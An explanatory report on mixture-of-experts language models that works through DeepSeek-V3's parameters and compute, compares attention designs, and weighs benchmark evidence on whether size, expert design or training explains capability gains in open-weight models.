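# What explains capability gains in mixture-of-experts language models: parameter count, expert design or attention?

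## How a mixture-of-experts model uses memory and computation

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only a small part of its network to process each token (a word or a piece of one). The model stores many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, picks a few of them to run on each token. Two numbers therefore describe the model's size. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and they determine how much memory is needed to hold the model. Its active parameters are the weights used to process one token, and they determine most of the computation when the text is short. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

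In a dense model, which has no experts, every weight runs on every token, so the total and active parameter counts are the same. That single count is a fair first guide to how capable the model is. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Greater Leverage* that neither count alone reliably predicts the performance of a model with experts. Developers also choose different ratios of active to total parameters. In *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, Raschka lists 75 models with experts from December 2024 to October 2026, with active shares from 2.9% to 20.8%.

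### Attention, then feed-forward

A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers from an embedding table, and each layer adds corrections to that vector. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of 129,280 entries.

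Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer.

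The feed-forward step then works on each token separately. One matrix widens the vector, a simple nonlinear function changes its numbers, and another matrix returns it to its original width. DeepSeek-V3 also uses a third matrix, whose output scales the widened vector number by number. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and need most of its computation (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*), so they are the natural place to look for savings.

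### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps attention as it was and puts many narrow feed-forward networks where the single wide one used to be. According to the technical report by DeepSeek (2024), 58 of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V3 have 256 routed experts each, plus one shared expert that runs on every token whatever the router chooses. (The first three layers are ordinary dense ones.) The usual argument for a shared expert, in Raschka's account, is that the routed experts then need not all learn the same common patterns. For each token, in each of the 58 layers, the following happens:

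1. The router takes the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for each routed expert, which gives 256 numbers, and squashes each into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the eight highest scores and drops the rest. This is top-k routing, with k = 8.
3. It divides the eight scores by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. The eight chosen experts and the shared expert each process the vector.
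5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its score and adds everything, including the shared expert's output, to the token's vector.

The output for a token with vector x is y = x + S(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where S is the shared expert, Eᵢ is a chosen expert and gᵢ is that expert's score divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores. For example, with four experts, k = 2 and scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, experts one and three run, with weights 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. The other two don't run for this token, and training on it doesn't update them.

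*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes how routers without any correction tend to settle on a small subset of experts, so that the model stores weights it hardly trains. The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ the probability the router gives it. The penalty grows when the same few experts have high values of both fᵢ and Pᵢ. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias for each expert that affects the choice of the top eight but not the weights gᵢ. After every training step, the training program slightly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert may take from a batch. Tokens above the cap go to another expert or skip the layer.

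Two ratios describe most of the design choices. Granularity is the width of a comparable dense feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. In DeepSeek-V3, each of the three dense layers is 18,432 wide and each expert is 2,048 wide, so the granularity is 9. The nine experts that run on each token are together as wide as one dense layer. The sparsity factor is the number of routed experts divided by the number of routed experts that run on each token, which is 256 / 8 = 32 in DeepSeek-V3.

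Granularity and the sparsity factor can vary independently. Replacing the 256 experts with 512 of half the width, and running 16 instead of 8, doubles the granularity without changing total or active parameters, apart from a slightly larger router. It also increases the number of expert combinations the router can choose from. Choosing 8 of 256 experts allows about 410 trillion combinations per layer, compared with 28 in Mixtral, an earlier open model that chooses 2 of 8. Adding experts without changing their width or the number that run raises the sparsity factor and the memory required, with almost no extra computation.

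Papers define granularity differently, so comparing their figures takes some care. Krajewski and colleagues use the ratio above and take the dense width to be four times the model's vector width. Tian and colleagues take it to be twice the vector width, so their best range of 8 to 12 equals 16 to 24 on Krajewski's scale. Li and colleagues invert the ratio and write 1/8 where others write 8.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3

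DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions are enough to calculate both its total and active parameter counts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million weights. With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, the routed experts alone have about 654 billion weights. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, count the remaining parts layer by layer, and the sum matches the published total.

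| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored (billions) | Run on one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, 256 in each of 58 layers | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared expert, one in each of 58 layers | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Dense feed-forward, 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input embeddings | 0.9 | one row of the table |
| Output matrix | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

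The nine experts that run for each token account for 23 billion of the active parameters. The total calculated here is 36.6 billion active parameters, or 37.6 billion if the whole embedding table is counted as active. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion is between the two.

Attention makes up 1.7% of the model's stored weights but 31% of those active for each token. Completely redesigning it would barely change the total parameter count. Doubling the number of routed experts would raise the total to about 1,325 billion and add roughly 0.1 billion active parameters, all in the routers. Readers can therefore infer a good deal about the experts, but almost nothing about attention, from a jump in total parameters between two releases.

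An expert takes up the same amount of memory whether or not a given token uses it. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, so 671 billion weights fill about 1.34 terabytes. An 8-bit format halves that. Training needs far more memory because the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, keeps several extra numbers for each one. In Zhang and Su's example setup, which is not DeepSeek's configuration, a weight, its gradient and its optimizer data together take 14 bytes. At that rate, the whole model would need about 9.4 terabytes, not counting intermediate results.

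### Operations per token

Computation has its own simple rules, which go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 operations per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and costs about twice as much again. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) counts the same way. Hence:

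- training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- computation per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many to train on the same text. Generating one token with V3 takes about 74 billion operations.

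Both rules leave out the work attention does when it compares a query with earlier keys and sums earlier values. This work multiplies activations with each other and uses no weights, so no parameter count includes it. It also grows with the length of the text. In DeepSeek-V3, a query and a key have 192 numbers each (128 for content, 64 for position) and a value has 128, which makes 2 × (192 + 128) = 640 operations per head for every earlier token, or about 5 million over 128 heads and 61 layers. While the model processes a prompt, the token at position L therefore needs about 5 million × L operations for attention, on top of the 74 billion for the weights. The two are equal near L = 15,000. At position 100,000, attention needs almost seven times as many operations as all the active weights together.

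*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 = 222 billion. Attention adds about 5 million operations in the forward pass for each earlier token, and three times that once the backward pass is included. The average token has about 2,048 others before it, so attention adds 31 billion operations, for a total of 253 billion, close to the published figure. The match is worse for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which the rule gives 432 billion and the paper lists 394 billion.

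Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the attention term because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, attention over a whole sequence takes as much computation as the weights when the sequence is twelve times as long as the model is wide, or 86,000 tokens for a model of V3's width. In V3 this happens at about 30,000 tokens, because its heads taken together are two to three times as wide as its vectors. The number of active parameters is therefore a good approximation of computation for a short question, but not for an agent that carries a whole code base in its context.

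### The KV cache and the kinds of attention

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model stores these in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, rather than recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token of context and every user with an open conversation. When a server handles many users, reading weights and caches from memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does.

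How much a token adds to the cache depends on the type of attention. If DeepSeek-V3 kept full keys and values for its 128 heads, each token would take about 4 megabytes. The model instead compresses them into one vector of 512 numbers per layer and stores that with 64 more numbers for position. At 2 bytes per number, these 576 numbers take 70 kilobytes across 61 layers, a 57-fold reduction. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 327 kilobytes for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kilobytes for LLaMA-3.1 405B, two dense models. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the three caches take about 7, 33 and 52 gigabytes.

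The compression also increases the arithmetic during generation. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of generation speed, explains that the matrices that expand the short vector back into keys and values can merge with the query and output matrices, so the model never has to expand it. But each head then works on 576 numbers instead of 192, and attention requires roughly 17 million operations per earlier token instead of 5 million. DeepSeek does this extra arithmetic to save memory, which is sensible when memory is the bottleneck.

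The table gives the five types that matter for current open models, with an example of each from Raschka's list. Many models use one type in some layers and a second type in others.

| Attention type | What a layer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | Several heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache shrinks | Qwen3 235B-A22B |
| Latent | The layer caches one short compressed vector per token in place of keys and values | DeepSeek-V3 |
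| Sliding-window | Each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens | MiMo-V2-Flash, five such layers for each full one |
| Sparse | The layer selects a limited set of earlier tokens for each query and skips the rest | GLM-5, together with latent attention |
| Linear | The layer folds all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, so the cost per token stops growing | Kimi K3, three such layers for each latent one |

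All of them save memory or operations at long context. Whether they also change what a model can do is a matter for measurement.

### Loss, benchmark scores and scaling efficiency

Researchers use two measures of quality, one of which is pretraining loss, taken directly from the training task. They calculate it by taking the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a held-out text and averaging the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2.0 means a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means 15%. Krajewski and colleagues describe the loss of a dense model with the usual formula c + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and c is the minimum loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself.

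A benchmark score is the share of a set of tasks that the model gets right. It is closer than loss to what users care about, but noisier. On a test with 500 questions, a model with a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of questions alone. Li and colleagues repeated training with five random seeds and found almost no variation in loss but some in task results. The two measures can also give conflicting results. *Complex KDA* (2026) compares two variants of a linear attention layer. The original has slightly lower loss, but each variant does better on some tasks, so the two are best treated as equal.

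Important differences in loss look tiny. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls with the 0.05th power of training computation, so doubling the computation lowers it by 3.4%, and a design that lowers it by 1% has the same effect as about 22% more computation. It therefore makes sense to report differences in computation rather than loss. Scaling efficiency is the factor by which a new design or recipe reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss. Tian and colleagues define it formally for models with experts as the computation of a dense model divided by that of the expert model when both reach the same loss. To test a prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens, a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and an expert model, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. The expert model reached a slightly lower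 loss and slightly better task results with less than a seventh of the computation. It also needs almost three times as much memory to store, which scaling efficiency doesn't measure.

Such factors do not carry over from one study to another. Tian and colleagues predict a factor of about seven at 10²² operations. Krajewski and colleagues, who used different expert designs and dense baselines and partly extrapolated, estimate twenty at 10²⁰ and more than forty at 10²⁵. Companies use the term even more loosely. Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, reported that Kimi K3 improved scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2 and credited the new architecture "together with refined training and data recipes". Even if accurate, that figure does not show how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

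### Why released models make poor experiments

DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and the Qwen3 model has 235 billion, but they also differ in active parameters (37 billion and 22 billion), routed experts per layer (256 and 128), shared experts (one and none) and attention (latent and grouped-query). The companies trained them on different texts. After pretraining, which yields a base model, each company ran its own instruction tuning on example answers and its own reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and successful attempts earn a reward. Any gap in benchmark scores is therefore a single observation with at least seven possible causes.

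Comparing more models is of limited help in separating the causes of capability gains, because a new release is often larger and sparser, with newer attention, and it usually has better data too. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of specialist knowledge, shows this difficulty even among dense Qwen models. A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a gain of 7.6 points in the Qwen3 generation and 14.8 points in the next, Qwen3.5. Experts cannot explain the difference, since all these models are dense. Better pretraining data is a plausible explanation, but the paper concedes that differences in later training might explain part of the change. Testing methods also vary. Kimi's footnotes to the K3 results list three different agent programs for running the models, depending on the benchmark. Jiguo Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large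 Language Models*, a survey of the field, concludes that scores from different papers cannot support causal comparisons at all. That is perhaps too strict for very large gaps between otherwise similar models, but it is right for differences of a few points.

A controlled experiment rules out rival causes by training new models that differ in one feature, with the same data, number of tokens and tests. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), for example, uses a reference model that runs 2 of 64 experts, each 384 wide. One variant runs 4 of 128 experts, each 192 wide, so total and active parameters match the reference and only the granularity differs. Another runs 4 of 64 experts at the full width, which keeps total parameters the same and doubles the active experts. The paper uses these variants to test whether the best training settings shift, and finds that they barely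 do when only the granularity changes. Equal-compute comparisons usually match the number of active experts to their width, as Li and colleagues do. Four experts run if each is a quarter as wide as the dense layer, and eight run if each is an eighth as wide, so every model does the same work per token.

Holding settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update) constant can make a comparison unfair, because different designs work best with different settings. Tian and colleagues found that, at large scale, models with experts train best with much larger batches than dense models and a slightly lower learning rate. This is because each expert learns from only part of a batch, which averages one thirty-second with DeepSeek-V3's routing. They therefore estimated good settings for each compute budget before comparing designs.

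What an experiment holds fixed can reverse its result. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of using experts shrinks as models grow, and that dense models eventually overtake models with experts. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens and made every expert as wide as a dense layer. Krajewski and colleagues varied both and found that the advantage grows with scale. A larger model needs more text to perform at its best, so fixing the number of tokens had held the larger models back.

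The remaining difficulty is that these experiments used much smaller models than Kimi K3. The largest model in Li and colleagues' experiments has 6.6 billion total parameters and the largest in Tian and colleagues' has 28 billion, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. Using these results to explain a model like K3 means assuming that the trends continue to hold in models at least 100 times larger.

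## Released open-weight models: scores against size, and scores when size stays the same

Released models are messier evidence than controlled experiments, but they show how scores relate to size at full scale and how much scores can rise when size stays the same.

### Independent scores

Companies choose which results to publish about their own models, so outside scores are a better starting point. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, publishes an Intelligence Index, currently a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.0 (January 2026) dropped three tests on which Kimi K2.5 scores 85% or more, and version 5.0 (October 2026) dropped four others. Scores from different versions are therefore on different scales, so Kimi K2.6's score of 54 in April 2026 doesn't show that it is weaker than MiniMax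 M2, which scored 61 in late 2025, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*.

Two other indices avoid this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model by finding the values that best fit all the results together. Artificial Analysis uses it for its Progress Index, and the research institute Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. For scale, Epoch AI's index puts OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 about 8 points apart.

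### Twelve models on one scale

The Progress Index scores and most of the parameter counts in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. Most release dates and attention types come from Raschka's list. The numbers in parentheses are ranks, where 1 is the highest score, the largest count or the newest release.

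| Model | Released | Attention | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 23, 2026 (1) | Linear, latent | 2,800 (1) | 104 (1) | 341 (1) |
| Tencent Hy4 | Aug 28, 2026 (6) | Latent, sparse | 774 (3) | 50 (2) | 327 (2) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sep 10, 2026 (5) | Sparse, sliding-window | 748 (4) | 16 (6) | 324 (3) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 21, 2026 (3) | Grouped-query, sliding-window | 1,020 (2) | 42 (3) | 321 (4) |
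| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 26, 2026 (7.5) | Linear, sparse | 180 (7) | 6 (10) | 320 (5) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 26, 2026 (7.5) | Linear, latent, sparse | 320 (6) | 18 (5) | 319 (6) |
| Step 5 Preview | Sep 20, 2026 (4) | Grouped-query, sliding-window, sparse | 600 (5) | 27 (4) | 318 (7) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Oct 15, 2026 (2) | Linear, grouped-query | 120 (9) | 12 (7.5) | 284 (8) |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | Feb 2026 (9) | Linear, grouped-query | 125 (8) | 10 (9) | 261 (9) |
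| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 4, 2025 (12) | Grouped-query, sliding-window | 117 (10) | 5.1 (11) | 240 (10) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | Sep 9, 2025 (11) | Linear, grouped-query | 80 (12) | 3 (12) | 225 (11) |
| INTELLECT-3 | Nov 26, 2025 (10) | Grouped-query | 107 (11) | 12 (7.5) | 221 (12) |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's total parameter count includes 196 billion weights in lookup tables, which Artificial Analysis leaves out. Kimi K3.1 Pro is assumed to use the same type of attention as Kimi K3, which has the same parameter counts, and Qwen3.5 122B-A10B is assumed to use the same type as the larger Qwen3.5 model. The dates for Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are those of their first releases, but their scores appear to be from later versions.

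Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With twelve models, the denominator is 12 × 143 = 1,716. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, is fifth by score and tenth by active parameters, so d = 5 and it adds 25 to Σd².

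| Score compared with | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 18 | 0.94 |
| Active parameters | 67.5 | 0.76 |
| Release date | 82.5 | 0.71 |

Total parameters appear to explain scores much better than the other factors, but much of that advantage comes from which models are available to compare. Artificial Analysis' page for models above 150 billion parameters lists only the highest scorers, the lowest at 318, so older large models such as DeepSeek-V3 are missing. The table's four models from before August 2026 all have 125 billion parameters or fewer. A table of old small models and new large ones will show a strong correlation between size and score even if the real cause is something else that improved over time.

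The table also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B because no attention type or date is listed for it. It has 13 times the total parameters and 16 times the active parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next but scores 318, two points lower. Across all eleven models on the page for large models, the score's correlation falls to 0.42 with total parameters and 0.27 with active parameters.

Epoch's scores, which also cover weaker and older large models, give a different order of predictors, and the best predictor on one index is the worst on the other. Twelve mixture-of-experts models have both an Epoch score and an entry in Raschka's list: DeepSeek V3, R1 and V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. They were released between December 2024 and April 2026. Across these models, the rank correlation with Epoch score is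 0.91 for release date, 0.67 for total parameters and 0.36 for active parameters.

Twelve models are too few to settle this. Even if they were independent draws, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.71 would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. They aren't independent, because Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3's design (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*) and GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's attention. Larger models also tend to be newer, with a correlation of 0.75 between size and date in the table above. If "1017" in the name of the tested DeepSeek version means October 17, that one date raises the correlation between score and date from 0.71 to 0.78.

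Comparing models of similar size is more informative. INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL both have 12 billion active parameters, with totals of 107 and 120 billion respectively, yet Nemotron scores 63 points higher, which is more than half the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table. Scores can therefore differ widely between models with similar parameter counts. The two models were released eleven months apart and differ in attention, expert design and training, so this comparison can't show which of these mattered.

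Removing weights from a finished model has a smaller effect. The company Multiverse Computing derived HyperNova 60B from gpt-oss-120b. HyperNova has half the total parameters of the original and nearly the same number of active ones, and it scores 224 against the original's 240. This is closer to an experiment than most comparisons here, because one model was made from the other. But a cut-down model may score lower than a model of the same size trained from scratch, and Multiverse may have trained HyperNova further to limit the damage.

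Comparing base models removes differences in instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Based on Trinity's technical report, Raschka describes the base models of Trinity Large (400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active) and GLM-4.5 (355 billion total, 32 billion active) as practically identical in performance. Trinity matched an older model of similar total size with fewer than half the active parameters, though it also had newer attention and different pretraining data.

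The progress of the best open models is also evidence against active parameters as the main cause. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the highest open-weight score on its Intelligence Index had risen from 22 to 54 in a year. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 22, and Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion, tied for the top score of 54.

### Gains at constant size

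Some companies have released several models with the same parameter counts and attention. Their scores show how much performance can change when size and architecture stay the same. The table below gives four examples from Epoch's index.

| Models | Total / active (billions) | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to R1-0528 | 671 / 37 | 133.1 (Dec 2024) | 142.2 (May 2025) | 9.1 |
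| Qwen3 235B-A22B, two versions | 235 / 22 | 139.7 (Apr 2025) | 145.8 (Jul 2025) | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.6 | 1,000 / 32 | 145.6 (Nov 2025) | 151.6 (Apr 2026) | 6.0 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | 744 / 40 | 146.6 (Feb 2026) | 149.9 (Apr 2026) | 3.3 |

These gains are large compared with the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores have wide intervals, from 142.4 to 152.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking and from 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6. Part of that width is probably uncertainty about the scale itself, which would move all the scores together, but a 3-point difference between two models is still somewhat uncertain.

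The most dramatic case is DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released it within a month of V3 with the same architecture, and it scores 6.7 points higher. Epoch estimates total training computation at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for R1, about 6% more. Some of the gain requires more computation when the model is in use, though, because every extra token of reasoning takes another pass through the active parameters.

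The same model also scores differently with and without reasoning. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.5 122B-A10B 261 points with reasoning and 250 without.

**Kimi K2 to K2.7 Code.** All the models in this series have about a trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones and latent attention. Moonshot's own tests compare K2.5 with its predecessor, K2 Thinking:

| Test | K2 Thinking | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
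| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9% | 31.5% |

K2.5 mostly used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking, for example 25,000 per AIME problem instead of 30,000. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain its higher scores.

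Greater token use may explain part of the gain from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports that K2.6 uses significantly more tokens than K2.5. On GDPval-AA, which has models produce presentations, analyses and other office work, K2.6 is rated 1520 and K2.5 1309. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a lead of 211 means a judge should prefer K2.6's work about 77% of the time. Artificial Analysis gives these results without describing what Moonshot changed in training. The comparison can't be extended to K2.7 Code using the current version of the index, because Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists no score on it for either K2.6 or K2.7 Code.

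**MiniMax M2 to M2.7.** These models have 230 billion total parameters, 10 billion active ones and plain grouped-query attention. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives M2.5 a GDPval-AA rating of 1215, up from 1079 for M2.1. By the same Elo arithmetic, a judge should prefer M2.5's work to M2.1's about 69% of the time. M2.5 also needed slightly fewer output tokens to complete the whole index.

M2.5's score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer, fell from −30 to −41 even though correct answers rose from 22% to 25%. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so wrong answers must have risen from 52% to 66%, and declined questions must have fallen from 26% to 9%.

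M2.5 gave a wrong answer to about 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and declined the rest. For M2.7, released a month later with the same architecture, the figure is 34%. It fell similarly between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from 65% to 39%. Later training can evidently change, within months, how readily a model guesses. The small gain in correct answers from M2.1 to M2.5 suggests that adding knowledge is harder. Raschka notes that MiniMax published no detailed technical report for M2.5, so its training remains unclear.

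### Kimi K2.5's second pretraining

K2.5 had about twice as much pretraining as K2, so its gains can't all be credited to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot took a checkpoint from near the end of K2's pretraining and continued training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2 had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, each of the two runs took 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Their sum of 5.8 × 10²⁴ matches Epoch's estimate for K2.5.

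So the language model stayed the same size while its pretraining computation doubled. Moonshot also gave programming text a larger share, limited how often any source could repeat, and added a vision encoder, a small network that converts images into vectors. A shorter stage on higher-quality data then extended the context from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. After that, the model was instruction-tuned, partly on answers written by K2 and K2 Thinking, and then trained with reinforcement learning.

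The report has one useful measurement of how much each training stage added. The team tested the model on text questions before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. GPQA Diamond rose from 84.3% to 86.4%, MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam) from 84.7% to 86.4%, and LongBench v2 (long documents) from 56.7% to 58.9%. The model's predecessor, K2 Thinking, scored 84.5% on GPQA Diamond. On that test, 15 trillion extra tokens and instruction tuning had left the model level with K2 Thinking, and the improvement came with reinforcement learning.

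That is a single test, and K2 Thinking is a demanding baseline because it had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The extra pretraining may also have made the later gains possible, but we can't tell without a version of K2.5 that skipped it. The step from K2 to K2.5 is therefore evidence about training as a whole, with architecture and text-model size held constant, and not about post-training alone.

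The program around a model can affect its score as much as the weights do. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. K2.5 scores 60.6% when its full history stays in the context, 74.9% when the program discards old material, and 78.4% when the model can split the search among several copies of itself. With the same weights, the scores differ by almost 18 points, more than any gain from K2 Thinking to K2.5 in the table above.

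### Different training on the same starting weights

A cleaner comparison uses two models trained from the same base model. Z.ai finished its own version of GLM-4.5-Air, and four months later Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 from the same base. The two models share their pretraining, experts, grouped-query attention and parameter counts (106 billion total, 12 billion active). Any difference in their scores on the same tests must come from what each company did after pretraining, or from how the tester ran the models.

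Comparing INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air has a big advantage over comparing versions within the Kimi and MiniMax series, where a company can change its pretraining data without changing the architecture. The comparison can measure the difference between two later-training recipes, but not the total value of later training, because GLM-4.5-Air also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Artificial Analysis gives INTELLECT-3 a Progress Index score of 221, but its page for medium-sized models has no entry for GLM-4.5-Air, so the difference can't be calculated from the independent figures.

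Two Qwen models do allow a rough calculation. Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder-Next by training the pretrained Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B further for programming, and the architecture is the same, according to Raschka. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 227 on the Progress Index, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next scores 225. Yet the extra training let Qwen3-Coder-Next outscore far larger models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on coding benchmarks at release.

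Two points is a very small difference on a scale where the twelve models above span 120, though the comparison isn't quite even because Qwen3 Next benefited from its reasoning mode. Further training on the same base can evidently produce a specialist without raising general capability much, so a big gain on a few tests is weak evidence of a big gain overall.

### Tuning to the tests

Gains at constant size may also come from training for the benchmarks, which companies can do without copying the questions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that developers can easily raise public scores by building reinforcement-learning tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Their composite score puts Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better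 software around the model.

This objection applies to the GDPval-AA gains of Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5, because Artificial Analysis lists the tasks as public. M2.5 got much better at office work but gave more wrong answers to factual questions, a pattern that narrow training might produce and that an average score can hide. Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, makes the same complaint about composite indices in general and says the Intelligence Index probably makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

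Private tests are the natural check because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 held-out tasks in simulated business software, is part of the current Intelligence Index but makes up only 5% of its weight. Tests of unusual skills are a weaker check. If much of open models' progress came from training for familiar benchmarks, they should trail closed models by more on tests that fewer developers prepare for.

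The best open models trail closed ones by more on two less familiar tests than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on the general index at four months in May 2026. The lag was 6 to 7 months on Epoch's index of cyber skills in October, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly in September. The difference of two or three months is a plausible rough estimate of how much familiar benchmarks overstate open models' abilities relative to closed ones. But it could also arise because the figures come from different months, or because closed laboratories may have put more work into cyber skills and vision.

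Even the larger lag, seven months, is consistent with a lot of real progress, because open models have to improve as fast as closed ones to keep the lag from growing. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Practice on benchmark questions alone is unlikely to explain that. Tuning probably inflates some of the gains at constant size, especially gains of a few points on popular public tests, but it doesn't account for all of them.

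### Does size limit what later training can do?

Size could still play an important role in all of these cases. A trillion-parameter model may have room for improvement that a smaller one lacks, and later training may only bring it out. The gains in a series like Kimi K2 to K2.6 would then come from a large model gradually reaching its potential.

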